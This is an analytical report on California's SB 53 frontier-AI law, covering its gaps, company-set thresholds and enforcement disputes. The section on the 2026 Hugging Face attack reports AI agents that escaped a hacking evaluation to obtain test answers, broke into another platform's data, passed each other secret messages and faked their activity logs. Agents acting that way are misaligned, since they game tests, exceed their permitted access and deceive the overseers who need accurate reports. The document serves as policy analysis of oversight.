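SB 53 imposes no duty of care and does not ban unreasonably dangerous releases. The enacted text also omits the July 2025 disclosure rule on shutdown. That month's amendments by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also required annual outside audits, starting in 2030 to give AI auditing firms time to develop. In September, Wiener dropped the audit requirement and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

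A trace of SB 1047's duty of care survives in SB 53's findings, where the Legislature wrote that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care". The Office of Emergency Services repeats the sentence on its website. The sentence creates no obligation, though a victim's lawyer might quote it in a negligence case.

Anthropic, which had only cautiously approved of SB 1047, supported SB 53. In a letter that the committee printed, it welcomed the bill's use of disclosure instead of the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates". It also argued that without a law, competition could push companies to weaken their safety programmes. Other supporters included the University of California, the California Federation of Labor Unions and Common Sense Media. Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, which had sponsored SB 1047, sponsored SB 53 with the Secure AI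 Project.

The Chamber of Progress, the Consumer Technology Association and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless Wiener made further changes. In a joint letter, the three trade groups seeking changes complained that a company could pay $1 million for "a possible paperwork error" and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. They also said the whistleblower standard, a "specific and substantial danger" to the public, was inherently subjective.

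These complaints were much smaller than those the same groups had made about SB 1047. The committee cautioned that some organisations might not have had time to update their positions after the last amendments. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that industry lobbying had weakened the bill.

### Who decides when a model is dangerous

SB 53 requires each large developer to set its own risk thresholds. This leaves the hardest definitions to company policy, whereas legislators tried to define unacceptable danger for every developer in the text of SB 1047.

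*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends this arrangement. It argues that AI changes so quickly that an early law may entrench bad rules and a late one may leave the public exposed. SB 53 lets companies use their technical knowledge to design safety practices and makes them disclose evidence that lawmakers can use later. Several contributors have since joined AI companies, whose interests the argument suits, although their moves do not refute it. Cuéllar, who helped lead Newsom's working group, is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on the report, is at OpenAI.

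A company can also adopt a rule that would be hard to put in a statute. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that accelerates AI research, and either observed or expected progress can meet it. In an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It had not observed enough acceleration from its current models to meet the threshold. A regulator would struggle to enforce a threshold based on expectations, because it would have to prove what the company expected.

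Outsiders have the same difficulty with Anthropic's threshold. A rival with the same data but a more modest forecast could adopt the same rule and conclude that the threshold had not been met. Five days before the filing, the independent evaluator METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It could make that estimate only because Anthropic gave it internal data, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

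It is also unclear whether SB 53 would require Anthropic to follow this part of its policy. The statute defines a framework as protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and faster AI research is not one of the listed dangers. The state could argue that faster research makes those dangers more likely, for example by producing models that evade control. A company could reply that the commitment was voluntary and that only the rest of its policy was legally binding.

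In October, METR had also published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developer did not intend) was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models had limited abilities, not because of its safeguards. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

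SB 53 lets a developer redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. The law does not require any outsider to read the full version. Anthropic let METR read it, but another company could publish a similar claim with similar redactions and show nobody the evidence.

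SB 53 requires a company to follow its framework but also lets it adopt a weaker one. The company must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. KQED reported that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, had warned that many of them were quietly walking back their commitments.

Read literally, SB 53 would let a company relax a test on 1 March, release a model on 2 March and disclose the change on 31 March. The state could reasonably reply that a developer must follow the version of its framework that it has published. Even then, the company could publish the weaker version on the morning of the release. The public would at least learn of the change, which it might not have before SB 53, and customers or employees might object. Whether that is enough depends on how much they can influence a company that is racing its competitors.

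### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first well-known accusation under SB 53 came about a month after the law took effect. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes a complaint by the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies. The complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI released in early February. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework.

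The Midas Project argued that a high rating triggered safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself, such as deception and sabotage, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. OpenAI replied that the framework required these safeguards only for models with both high cyber ability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It had found no such autonomy in the model. OpenAI acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the safety report published with the model.

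Nathan Calvin, whose organisation had sponsored SB 53, did not find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project added that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already achieved the highest scores in the world on autonomy tests. OpenAI had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes and its own experts' judgement. Even under its own reading, OpenAI wrote the condition, chose how to measure it and decided that the model did not meet it.

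A court would not have to accept OpenAI's reading. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, and the Attorney General could argue for reading the framework the same way. OpenAI could answer that a framework is not a contract and that courts usually read laws with penalties narrowly. A clearer rule would have avoided the argument, but SB 53 does not require clarity, and a company is easier to fine if its promises are precise.

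The Attorney General's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because SB 53 demands so little. He said a company only has to choose a voluntary plan, communicate honestly about it and follow it.

### Terms that a court would have to interpret

SB 53 bans misleading statements, with an exception for a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". An honest belief was a defence to perjury under SB 1047's early versions, but under SB 53 the belief must also be reasonable. The exception covers only statements. If OpenAI sincerely misread its own framework and failed to apply safeguards the framework required, good faith would not excuse that failure.

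The word "reasonable" brings back some of the judgement that lawmakers avoided by dropping the duty of care. Suppose a company's filter blocks all 50 requests for help with biological weapons in a test, and the company then announces that it blocks 99 per cent of such requests. A filter that missed one request in 20 would still pass that test about 8 per cent of the time. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the filter misses fewer than 1 per cent, the company would need to test about 300 requests without a miss. A court would have to examine the quality of the testing to decide whether a reasonable company would have made the claim after 50. But the company could avoid the question by reporting only the results of the 50 tests.

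To violate SB 53, a false statement must also be "materially" false, a term the law does not define. In securities law, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. SB 53 is meant to inform the public and the government, who may care about different things. An error in the number of test questions might matter little to a customer but a lot to an expert checking the company's conclusion.

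Developers must publish a new transparency report for an updated model only if the model has been "substantially modified." A large developer must explain in its framework how it decides this, so it sets its own threshold. If it counts only updates that raise a model's score on a hacking test by at least 10 points, it could release twelve monthly updates that each add 3 points without publishing a new report, even though the score would rise by 36 points in total. Comparing each update with the last reported version would prevent this, but the law does not specify which comparison to use. Smaller frontier developers must also publish transparency reports, but they do not have to publish a framework explaining how they decide.

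### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of an internal test of their hacking ability and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, apparently to get the answers to the test. The Institute for Law & AI explains that OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity to measure what the models could do. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that about 700 AI agents took part over roughly two and a half days, and that Hugging Face found they had accessed five customer datasets.

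At a legislative hearing on 10 August, a deputy director of the Office of Emergency Services testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. His testimony is consistent with the definitions of three of the four kinds of critical safety incident, which require death, injury or catastrophic damage. Neither company reported any.

The remaining kind, a model's deception of its developer, is harder to rule out. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported later in August that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI had designed the test to provoke hacking, not deception of OpenAI, so the exception for tests designed to provoke deception probably does not apply.

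The dispute would then be about whether the deception showed "materially increased catastrophic risk", as the definition requires. OpenAI could argue that agents searching for test answers, with their usual filters off, were nowhere near killing 50 people. The state could answer that hundreds of agents had escaped containment and broken into another company without human direction, and that the next target might have been a hospital. The state has the better argument, because the item on deception exists to catch warning signs before anyone is harmed. METR and Redwood published their evidence after the official testified.

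Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He is probably right about reporting, since the bill's incident-reporting rule covered dangerous behaviour that no user had asked for. It is less clear that the bill would have prevented the attack. It required developers to assess a model before using it internally, but that requirement did not apply to evaluation, which is what OpenAI was doing. The bill's rules on cybersecurity and shutdown would still have applied, and an auditor might have noticed weak monitoring.

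OpenAI let METR and Redwood investigate only 18 days of activity, although it had detected irregularities in May. The two groups also agreed not to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked. An auditor required by SB 1047 could have assessed the developer's compliance without accepting such terms.

At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Later that month, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Newsom's September order then revived two of the main ideas Wiener had given up, kill switches and independent auditors.

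Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. News reports describe claims under the Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, neither of which depends on SB 53's thresholds for casualties and damage. These laws also let the state seek more than a fine, and Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and surrender any profits from them. He seeks a penalty of only $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so the orders may matter more than the penalty.

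According to Xinhua, the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents of lost control to investigators but disclosed only 27 publicly. If that is true, whether the public statements were misleading depends on whether they presented the 27 incidents as a complete list or as examples. OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026) that the suit seemed to single out one company for a problem every major laboratory had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI had published since the attack.

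### Federal law and the White House accord

SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. It also allows California's Office of Emergency Services to accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's, if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent. California could therefore defer to a national system without repealing SB 53.

Attempts to override state AI laws began before Newsom signed SB 53. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing these laws from a budget bill. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, then suggested that it might use its powers to override them. California Attorney General Bonta and 23 other attorneys general objected that December (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*,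 2025). The same month, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the task force would need to persuade a judge.

Congress could override SB 53 more directly. Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (2026) reports that a comprehensive AI bill, supported by OpenAI and Anthropic, was still before Congress in mid-November 2026. California's approach has spread beyond New York. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also lists Illinois among the states with laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

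The federal government has also revived outside audits, but as a voluntary commitment. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported on 3 December in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The deadline implements an accord that Trump signed with AI companies on 29 September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. Until then, the auditors will have no common federal standard to apply and may have to start with the companies' own frameworks.
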